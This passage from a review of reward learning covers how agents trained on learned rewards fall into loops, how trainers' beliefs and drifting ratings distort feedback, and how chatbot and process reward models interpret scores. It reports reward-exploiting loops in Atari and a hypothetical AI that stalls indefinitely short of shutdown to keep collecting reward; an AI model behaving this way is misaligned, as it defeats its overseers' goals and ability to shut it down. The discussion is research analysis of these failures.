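with β above 0 and at most 1. Because the task never ends, they measure value relative to the best long-run average: V∗(s) is how much more reward the agent can expect from s onward than that average would give it. In the example, if we set the value of the waiting state to 0, the intermediate state is worth about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8. The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the goal because it is only one step away. The proxy with +1 has a β of about 0.10, and a β of just over 0.06 would already be enough to trap the agent.

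The first theorem applies to any fixed minimum share of value, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy's average has a true average of −1. For a share of 10%, the proof shows that an M above 900 and an ε below about 0.033 are sufficient, but the failure can happen under much milder conditions, as in the example with M = 20.

The second theorem shows how the learned reward could come to reflect value. Suppose people choose between segments by bootstrapped return, but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the values of the two states where the steps end. The algorithm can fit these choices only by giving the end states rewards that differ by the same amounts as their values. With unlimited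 data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is therefore the value function plus a constant, with β equal to 1.

The third theorem applies this to the three states. Even if people judge the future perfectly, so that their expectations are given by V∗, the agent trained on the learned reward ends up with −1. This holds for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that M exceeds a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With longer segments, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

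### Why the two results differ

Knox and colleagues' theorem also assumes perfect judgement, so one can apply both kinds of judgement to the same three states. Each column of the table gives the average amount an agent would collect per step if the column's quantity were its reward, with M = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy with +1 | Value | Optimal advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
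| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 | 18.6 | −1.19 |

With value as the reward, the agent receives 18.6 at every step for being close to the goal, although it gets no closer. Advantage compares the agent's prospects after a step with its prospects before it. Staying in place leaves them the same, so the agent gets no credit for its position. It loses 1.19, which is 1 for taking the step plus an average of 0.19 that it could have earned. In the language of shaping, value rewards the agent for arriving in a good state but subtracts nothing when it leaves, so the agent can collect the same future reward repeatedly.

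Value does not always cause this much trouble. Marklund and colleagues describe two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

A task that ends at its goal is an extreme case of the first property, since the agent can collect the reward there only once. Knox and Stone dealt with this by sending their agent back to the start. Marklund and colleagues' agent also returns to the start, but it fails because getting back to the goal takes so long. If the average wait were less than 19 steps instead of 100, moving on would score higher than staying, even under the faulty proxy. Making a task continuing therefore helps only if the agent can get back to the goal reasonably quickly.

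The theorems about misalignment cover only these three states, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V∗.

### The agent on the ladder

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports observed cases. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games using demonstrations and comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, from which they learned a reward function based on partial return. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward for being near the key at every step, but it could collect the key only once. In *Private Eye*, an agent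 paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

Both failures fit the two conditions well, but they are weaker evidence about human judgement than they seem. Ibarz and colleagues saw these loops when they froze a reward function from an earlier successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. That reward function appears to have come from simulated comparisons based on the game's score, so it can't reflect any person's expectations. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loops to imprecise timing, because a reward function that fits short clips can place a reward slightly too early. This has much the same effect as mixing value into the reward, but the cause is different.

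The loops did not persist when annotators kept providing comparisons during training, because they could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common. Continuing to optimise without new feedback removes this protection.

Their runs with human annotators are more relevant to what people judge. The annotators, who were contractors, were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. They still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and this created "reward pits" where the agent repeated useless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, so this is close to what Marklund and colleagues describe.

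The other two main examples follow the same logic as the three states, but both are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist teaches people with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist's learned reward gives credit for short periods of resistance, and a cured patient stops coming, it may repeat the short exercises forever. In the other, a person wants an AI system to shut down. If the system is rewarded for steps toward shutdown, it could keep taking such steps without ever finishing, because staying on lets it collect more reward.

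### Acting on a judgement without adding it up

The trap in the three-state task comes from how the agent uses the learned values. An agent that looks one step ahead and picks the action leading to the more valuable state avoids it. In the intermediate state, moving on leads to a state valued at 19.8 and staying leads to one valued at 18.6, so the agent moves on. In the waiting state, trying to move on gives it some chance of reaching 18.6 instead of 0, so it tries. This agent follows the best policy, while an agent that sums those same values as rewards follows the worst. The faulty proxy with +1 also works for the one-step agent, because 20 is more than 1.

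If the learned function Â is an advantage, the agent doesn't need to know where its actions lead. It takes the action with the highest Â, much as TAMER does with predicted feedback. Knox and colleagues recommend this as simpler and more efficient than treating Â as a reward, because the agent doesn't need to plan. They also use this approach to reinterpret how language models are trained.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which also assumes that people choose by regret but learns a policy without first learning scores. If the agent is penalised for straying too far from a reference policy, the optimal advantage can be written in terms of the optimal policy's action probabilities. The algorithm puts that expression into the preference model and adjusts the policy until the model predicts people's choices, so it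 never produces a reward that someone could add up by mistake.

The drawback is that a judgement about actions is tied to the circumstances in which people made it. Suppose somebody opens a door in the closed end of the corridor, so that stepping away from the goal at distance 3 now finishes the task in one step. Under the old advantages, that step still has a value of −1 and the step toward the old goal has a value of 0. A greedy agent will therefore walk three steps to the old goal, while an agent that knew the true reward of −1 per step could replan and leave through the door. Knox and colleagues mention that a real reward function may generalise better when the environment changes, and that it lets an agent improve by learning from the long-term results of its own actions.

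A greedy agent also repeats its trainers' consistent mistakes. An agent that maximises the sum of true rewards could discover those mistakes, but one that sums the trainers' faulty judgements lacks this advantage and may also learn to loop through actions they judge positively.

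## How do a trainer's mistaken or changing expectations alter what an agent learns?

A trainer who judges an action by where it leads has to predict what the agent will do next (its policy π) and how the world will respond (the transitions P). If the trainer is wrong about either, even careful feedback can teach the wrong behaviour. The agent also interprets each signal using the designer's assumed formula for how people give feedback, which may be wrong about the trainer.

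### A road beside a cliff

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give a version of the cliff-path example in which a trainer compares two clips of a car, one on a short cliff road and one on a longer inland road. The car drives well in both. A trainer who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road because it saves time. But a car trained on that preference may copy the clip imperfectly and go over the edge, or it may copy the clip and then make a mistake after the point where the clip ended. A trainer who expects poor driving will prefer the inland road, and a skilled car trained on that preference will take the longer route for no benefit.

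The regret model can't represent this difference between trainers, because its optimal advantage, A∗, assumes that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace A∗ with the advantage under the policy that the trainer expects the agent to follow after training:

f(σ) = α Σ γᵗ A_belief(sₜ, aₜ)

α sets how consistently people choose the segment with the higher score. The trainer's capability belief is the corresponding action-value function, Q_belief. If the trainer expects optimal behaviour, the formula reduces to the regret model.

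A two-step game shows how a trainer's belief about the agent's later choices changes which first action the trainer should prefer. The agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a second choice, where it either wins 1 or loses 1. The trainer labels only the first choice. An agent that picks the winning action 90% of the time gets 0.8 on average from the risky action, while one that picks it 30% of the time gets −0.4. The trainer should therefore prefer the risky action for the first agent and the safe action for the second.

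### Why a perfect agent can be the wrong assumption

A trainer with enough labels could also teach the agent to win at the second choice, and would then be right to expect perfect play. Dandekar and colleagues accept that trainers should assume an optimal agent if comparisons are unlimited and free of error, and the agent can carry out any policy. But training usually relies on a limited set of comparisons. The agent's network may also be too small to represent the best policy, or its motors may not execute commands exactly.

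The ideal beliefs are therefore defined for a fixed set of segment pairs. They would lead a trainer to choose, from all possible sets of labels for those pairs, the one that trains the agent with the highest return. Nobody could calculate this in practice, because it would mean training an agent on every possible set of labels, and Dandekar and colleagues use the ideal only as a theoretical reference point. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal beliefs as accurate, but the definition only requires them to be useful, and a false belief could happen to produce the best labels.

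They then prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can cost. If the trainer's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so the loss could be as much as half of that.

An error of δ can make the trainer prefer a worse action only if that action's value is within δ of the best action's value, so the agent loses at most δ each time it visits the state. In the worst case, the agent is in that state at every step, and the losses add up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the share of discounted time the agent spends in the state gives a tighter bound. If that share is 10%, the loss in the example is at most 0.5.

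The proof assumes that trainers compare single steps and always choose according to their beliefs, and that the agent stores a separate choice for each state and obeys every label. It also treats an action's value under the ideal belief as its true value for the trained agent, although the paper defines the two separately. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest one into the formula. This works if the errors are in different states, but if a trainer overrates one action and underrates another in the same state, the errors add up. The paper also gives a version for inconsistent trainers, but none for neural networks, where a wrong label in one state can change the agent's behaviour in others.

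### Assumed noise and actual noise

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of wrong beliefs on a grid of 49 cells, with a goal worth +200 and two cliff cells worth −200 between the start and the goal. The agent took a random action with a fixed probability, to represent any limit on its abilities. A program generated the preferences on the assumption that the agent would act as well as possible given some level of randomness, which could differ from the true level. The agents then learned from 100 random runs by contrastive preference learning. The table shows their average returns.

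| Randomness the trainer assumes | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the correct assumption gives the highest return. When the actual randomness is 0.3 or 0.5, a trainer who assumes a perfect agent teaches it to walk too close to the cliffs.

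The exception is the column for 0.1, where assuming a perfect agent gives 3.11 and the correct assumption gives only 1.47. A smaller error in the assumed randomness isn't always better either. For an agent with a randomness of 0.5, assuming 0.1 is worse than assuming 0, and for a perfect agent, assuming 0.3 is worse than assuming 0.5.

Underestimating a perfect agent also lowers return by between 4.4 and 6.2, while wrongly assuming a perfect agent lowers it by only 0.37 when the actual randomness is 0.3 and 1.09 when it is 0.5. If the four levels of randomness were equally likely and the trainer didn't know which was true, assuming a perfect agent would give the best average return in this grid. So the experiment supports matching beliefs to the agent's abilities when the trainer knows them, but gives little reason to be pessimistic by default.

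### Changing what people expect of a car

The preferences in the grid came from a program that followed the belief-based model, so a separate study tested whether people's beliefs affect their preferences. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow driver or stayed behind.

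After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

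The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, which could have distorted the comparison because the videos may have affected which answers people felt sure about. The crash could also have made people more cautious in general, without changing what they thought of the car. GPT-4 rated the crash group's written comments about the car's skills as less favourable, which suggests that their opinion of the car did change, but people who have just watched a crash would probably mention it anyway when asked what the car should learn. Nobody trained a car on the answers, so the study doesn't show that better beliefs lead to better driving.

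Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling trainers about the agent's known limitations, collecting preferences in rounds, and showing trainers clips of the latest agent before each round. The clips should be a representative sample of its behaviour, because hiding its failures would manipulate trainers and make their feedback less reliable.

This advice is sensible, but the ideal belief depends on how good the agent will be after training, which clips of the current agent can't show. Frequent rounds make the gap between the current and trained agent smaller.

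Better information about a learner can also change how people teach it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught rules to a learner by showing it objects. When the learner displayed what it had learned, teachers who would otherwise have been badly mistaken about its progress judged it more accurately. In one condition, the learner lacked a feature it needed for one of the rules. Teachers who could see its progress gave more examples, continuing until they realised it could never learn the rule.

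### Expecting success and correcting failure

How often a robot has succeeded also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They could push the arm toward the correct hole whenever they chose. The competent robot headed for the correct hole in 75% of its 64 attempts, and the incompetent one in 25%.

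People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). This was nearly the opposite of the expected result, which was that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes.

The incompetent robot headed for the wrong place 48 times, compared with 16 for the competent one. Supervisors may have corrected the competent robot more readily because they had higher standards for a robot that usually succeeded, or they may have tired of correcting the incompetent robot's more frequent mistakes. An algorithm that treats the absence of a correction as approval would wrongly learn that the incompetent robot's uncorrected mistakes were acceptable.

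### Mistakes about how the world works

A trainer can predict the agent's choices correctly and still be wrong about their effects. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood and gets stuck on it. The robot sensibly cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating, and an algorithm that assumes the owner does know may infer that the owner dislikes this good behaviour.

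Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, estimates the person's reward function and their beliefs about the transitions together. It assumes that the person works out what the robot ought to do, given both, and rates the robot by how closely it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π is the somewhat random policy the person would expect from the robot. If the highest rating is 5 and the person's policy gives the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is 5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 3. This is close to a graded version of the label reading, except that the person's idea of the right action depends on beliefs that may be false.

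Gong and Zhang tested GeReL in a simulated grid where the person falsely believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and its "down" command moved it up. GeReL's estimate of the reward function was 12.2 units from the truth. When the same method assumed that the person's beliefs were correct, its estimate was 26.7 units from the truth, and it learned roughly the opposite of the person's true preferences.

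A small study with people also tested GeReL, which allows for mistaken beliefs about what a robot will do. A robot fetched coffee in the rain and could use an umbrella to stay dry, but might then spill the coffee. Twelve valid participants rated a humanoid robot and another 12 rated a wheeled one. The experimenters had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but the people who saw it expected more spills than those who saw the wheeled robot (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about it getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings, GeReL correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the reverse. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two small groups, and a random guess would have a 50% chance of getting the direction right.

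More data doesn't fully solve this problem, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same ratings. A low rating for driving over a rug might mean that the person wants to protect the rug or thinks the robot will get stuck on it. GeReL needs prior assumptions about which explanations are likely. Marklund and Van Roy's method avoids some of this ambiguity by comparing segments that end in the same state, but it also relies on an assumption about how people choose.

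Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested the effect of beliefs about the world in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. The researchers told some people that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so people couldn't revise their beliefs by watching her.

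People gave feedback by choosing between routes, dragging a planned route to correct it, or placing obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and plan again. With all three kinds of feedback, those who thought the edges were dangerous favoured routes suited to slippery ground. In the analysis, the change in people's beliefs accounted for a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs didn't explain. Some people may have followed what they took to be a hint, or the single question about slipping may have measured their beliefs imperfectly.

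The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the figure of 0.46 depends on the statistical model. The instructions were also much blunter than most real misconceptions. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that a designer could avoid the problem by collecting corrections instead of preferences.

Watching the agent act may not correct a trainer's false belief either. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious trainer might stop the agent before it tries the action that would prove the trainer wrong. The same could happen with Dandekar and colleagues' clips. If trainers always steer the car inland, even a perfectly representative sample of clips won't show how well it handles the cliff road.

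### When the agent misinterprets its trainer

A trainer's false beliefs do much less harm if the agent's model of the trainer accounts for them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared two ways of inferring a simulated person's rewards from their behaviour. One used the correct model of the person's irrationality, and the other assumed that the person was rational apart from random mistakes. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

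In one of their examples, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off. An algorithm that assumes the person saw both infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much. If it accounted for how far the person had looked, it would infer nothing about the distant reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, similarly found that an algorithm could recover accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations if it first learned the person's mistaken idea of how the world worked.

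No model of a person will be perfect, so designers need to know how accurate it has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines this for algorithms that learn from demonstrations. It proves that in tasks with continuous actions, a model can be as close as you like to a person's true behaviour in every state and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

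The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves as the standard model predicts except in a tiny range around each action in the data. Suppose people with one particular goal are a billion times more likely than predicted to choose an action in that range. If the range is narrow enough, their overall behaviour still closely matches the prediction. But the observed action is now strong evidence for that goal, and an algorithm that uses the standard model does not account for that evidence.

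Real people are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the places the data happens to cover. Hong and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downward by at least some constant c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the true and assumed behaviour

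where the difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. Roughly, the assumption rules out cases where raising the reward for chocolate makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. It fails in some simple navigation tasks, so designers can't take it for granted.

When people have false beliefs about transitions, the difference in behaviour is at most proportional to the size of the mistake divided by (1 − γ)². Dividing by (1 − γ)² makes the bound 100 times larger at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times larger at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee becomes weak when people look far ahead.

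In simulations, errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the models of human behaviour were nearly right. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding, because assuming that a person is rational can be a large error. Neither study used evaluative feedback, so the effects could differ in size for ratings.

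A single model of ratings may not fit everyone, even when they share a goal. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players look for three cards that satisfy certain matching rules. Nearly everyone gave correct selections top marks, but they differed in how they gave partial credit. Nine considered only how many cards belonged to the solution, seven considered only how many matching rules the selection satisfied, and 20 considered both.

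A simple formula fitted to each person's scores explained 84% of the variation on average, so most of that variation was systematic. Georgiou and colleagues then trained simulated learners on scores generated by these formulas, and the learners picked up the game significantly better from some scoring strategies than from others. Averaging several people's scores mixes their strategies, and the result may not match any one trainer's.

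### Noise, bias and drift

Random mistakes are the easiest to handle. In simulations with right-or-wrong feedback after every step, *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) found that agents still learned the correct behaviour as long as fewer than half of the signals were wrong. A fixed bias, like that of the trainer who imagined a second exit from the corridor, doesn't average out.

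Drift is different again, because more data can make the estimate worse. Suppose a trainer's standard changes steadily, so that the score for the same action moves by d with each signal. The average of the last n signals then lags behind the current standard by d(n − 1)/2. If each signal also has random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is

σ²/n + d²(n − 1)²/4

The table uses σ = 2 and d = 0.02.

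| Signals averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 15.92 | 15.93 |

Averaging about 27 signals works best here. If the drift affects every action equally and the agent tries them all equally often, the ranking of the actions stays the same. But if the agent tries one action early, when the trainer is lenient, and another later, the first will look better than it should.

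### How consistent are repeated scores?

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how people's ratings drift by showing 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. The workers weren't told that the last 100 clips were identical to the first 100. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

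People who chose between "good" and "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. Those who used the scale gave exactly the same score for 25.2%, a score within one point for 58.2%, and within two points for 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback are about equally consistent if we tolerate small differences. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, since someone who answered at random would agree with themselves 50% of the time with two evenly used buttons, and about 40% of the time within two points on an evenly used scale.

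If each person had a fixed opinion of each clip and sometimes pressed the wrong button, 76.3% agreement would mean that about 86% of presses matched the person's opinion. A designer using Advise also needs to know how often the opinions themselves were right, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

Many people's standards changed even though the robot's behaviour had not. For 74 of the 90 people, average scores moved by more than half a point on the scale or more than five percentage points with the buttons. Of those 74, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. The count of 74 is somewhat inflated because, at this level of consistency, chance alone would push roughly a quarter of the people with buttons past the threshold. By a stricter statistical test, 42 people changed significantly, 27 of them in the group that used the scale. The session lasted about half an hour, so the study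 can't show what happens over days or weeks.

### Should recent feedback count for more?

TAMER's updates give recent feedback more weight in case trainers' standards change, as Knox and Stone suspected they do. In the simplest case, where each update moves an estimate 10% of the way toward the latest signal, a signal from 20 updates ago counts 12% as much as a new one. If the trainer's standard drifts steadily, the estimate lags behind it by the amount it drifts over nine signals, however long training lasts.

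The drawback is that the noise never averages out completely. With 10% updates, the estimate is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 19 signals, even after thousands of key presses. If the agent's model shares features between situations, new feedback about common situations can also overwrite still-correct lessons about a rare one.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on why the feedback changed. Suppose a trainer preferred to keep a car away from the cliff because it drove badly, but it now drives well. The old preferences suited the earlier driving, so the agent should give them less weight. But if the trainer has become tired or careless, the older feedback is better. The scores alone may look the same in both cases.

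A designer can also compare each score with the trainer's recent average. Yu and colleagues tried this with a window of 20 scores, counting anything above the average as positive and the rest as negative. TAMER agents trained this way did worse on average than agents trained on the "good" or "bad" ratings or on the raw scores, possibly because the average is high after a run of good moves, so another good move can count as bad. Ji and Chen got a different result with five-second windows, but they compared clips with one another and didn't have to decide which were good in absolute terms.

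Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, sorts all the scores so far into a high group and a low group and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one of them. Agents trained with it earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on the two-button ratings, on a task where returns could range from −50 to 14.

Another approach is to help trainers keep to one standard. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier runs and their scores next to each new run. Two have the predicted returns closest to the new run's, and two have the most similar movements. Trainers can also revise the old scores, so if they change their minds, they can update the earlier data instead of contradicting it. In a small test, a simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores. The test had no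 comparison group without the earlier runs on display, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

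## Are ratings of a language model's answers rewards, forecasts or verdicts?

Chatbot developers also have to decide what people's feedback measures. They usually use people's ratings or comparisons of answers to train an algorithm to score answers, then train a language model to get high scores. They call this score a reward, but they don't add it up over a conversation.

### One answer, one step

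A conversation fits the definition of a multi-step task. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next answer, and the user's reply leads to the next state. But the standard training method, which developers used for ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2, treats each answer as a complete task. Knox and colleagues point out that this sets the discount factor γ to 0 across turns, as in TAMER, and that nobody has explained why.

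Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy. If the model recommends one immediately, the user gets 3 points of satisfaction and leaves. If it first asks what the laptop is for, the user gets 1 point for that turn and 5 for the better recommendation that follows. If the score is a reward for the current turn, a model that ignores later turns (γ = 0) recommends a laptop immediately, because 3 is more than 1. If raters instead consider where each answer leads, they score the question higher, so the same model asks it.

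The turns of a conversation are different from the steps in writing a single answer, though the two are easy to confuse. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often use reinforcement learning for this, with a reward of 0 until the last token. This is a way to find a high-scoring answer, but it involves no planning over the conversation because the user doesn't reply between tokens.

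Setting the discount factor γ to 0 is also arbitrary, since comparisons of single steps can't determine γ if people judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues resolve this by interpreting the learned score as the optimal advantage, for which any γ gives the same best policy. This interpretation doesn't require developers to change their code.

This makes the method consistent, but it isn't evidence of how raters think. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in return equals the difference in advantage, so we can't use these comparisons to distinguish raters who forecast returns from raters who judge advantage. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game, not from people reading chatbot answers.

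The distinction would matter if a developer wanted to optimise whole conversations. Comparing answers to the same prompt leaves an unknown constant in their scores, so adding up the scores over a conversation could reward a model for keeping the user talking or for ending the conversation early. Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a real reward function instead. But learning with that model was slow and unstable even in the delivery game, and they leave applying it to tasks as complex as dialogue as an open problem.

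### A regret formula for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, base a training method called RePO on the idea that people judge by regret. They argue that people evaluate an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. RePO defines regret as

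regret(s, a) = V∗(s) − Qμ(s, a)

where μ is the policy that produced the text. Knox and colleagues' formula has Q∗ in place of Qμ. With Qμ, the regret also includes the mistakes that the writer is likely to make later, much as Dandekar and colleagues' model includes the trainer's expectations of the agent.

If training penalises a model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the regret becomes

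regret(s, a) = −α [log(π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − D]

Here α is the strength of the penalty, and D measures how far μ's later choices diverge from those of the best policy, π∗. Using only the logarithm term gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without first learning a separate score. RePO adds D, which it estimates from the rest of the recorded answer.

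RePO generally did better than DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test in which another language model judges the answers, a model with 4 billion parameters won 60.1% of comparisons after RePO training and 44.5% after DPO. On the MATH benchmark, it solved 65.5% of problems after RePO and 56.7% after DPO. But KTO did better than RePO on both tests, with 63.9% on Arena-Hard and 67.4% on MATH. KTO learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and assumes that losses weigh more than gains. The results therefore don't show that regret is the best way to interpret preferences.

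Kim and colleagues also tested whether RePO needs extra training examples showing that an unfinished solution is worse than a finished one. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added 30,000 comparisons that favoured the complete version. With a smaller model, this raised DPO's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO stayed at about 80%. This fits their claim that the regret formula already accounts for the difference. However, in their main comparison DPO scored 77.3% on the same problems without the extra data, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

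None of this is direct evidence about human judgement. The general preference data was produced synthetically, with answers generated by language models. In the maths data, the preferred solution was the one with the correct final answer.

### Is this step correct, or will it lead to the right answer?

Step-by-step mathematics allows a more direct comparison between judgements and forecasts, because researchers can label the same kind of reasoning in both ways. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. To train a process reward model, developers can ask people whether each step is correct. They can also have a language model continue from the step several times and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, reach the right answer:

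label = (number of successful rollouts) / K

If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is 1, each rollout gives one sample of the return. The label is therefore a noisy estimate of Qπ(s, a), where π is the model that writes the continuations. With K = 8 rollouts and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18. More rollouts reduce this noise, but the label is still a forecast of success rather than a judgement of correctness.

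Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared labels from people, a language model acting as a judge, and rollouts. They trained a process reward model with 7 billion parameters on each kind of label and tested each model on two tasks. One was to find the first error in a solution, if there was one. This task was scored by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The other was to choose the best of eight solutions, judged only by the final answer.

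| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, despite being fewer. The comparison between the model judge and the rollouts is fairer, because both were used to label the same solutions. Rollouts did best on the easiest problems but much worse on the hardest, where their F1 was 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels.

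The order reverses when the task is to choose a solution, though the differences are small and a majority vote among the eight solutions did better than all three (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how this task is scored. Models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so a scorer that penalizes the reasoning can lose points.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the kind of label. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable estimate of the probability that the whole solution is correct, at least if errors are independent. If each score is a forecast of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same outcome repeatedly. Suppose the chance of success after each of three successive steps is 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The product is 0.4, although the last forecast is that success is certain. Zhang and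 colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other two kinds of model.

### Why rollouts mislabel steps

A forecast depends on who will continue the work. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight rollouts from a model succeeded. Labels made this way with seven different models agreed with people's step labels only 61% to 67% of the time, and larger models did not clearly do better.

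Two kinds of error explain much of the disagreement. A wrong step can look right because the model corrects it later, and a correct step can look wrong because the model makes a mistake after it. The first error is common because a step counts as right if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a model recovers from a wrong step only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

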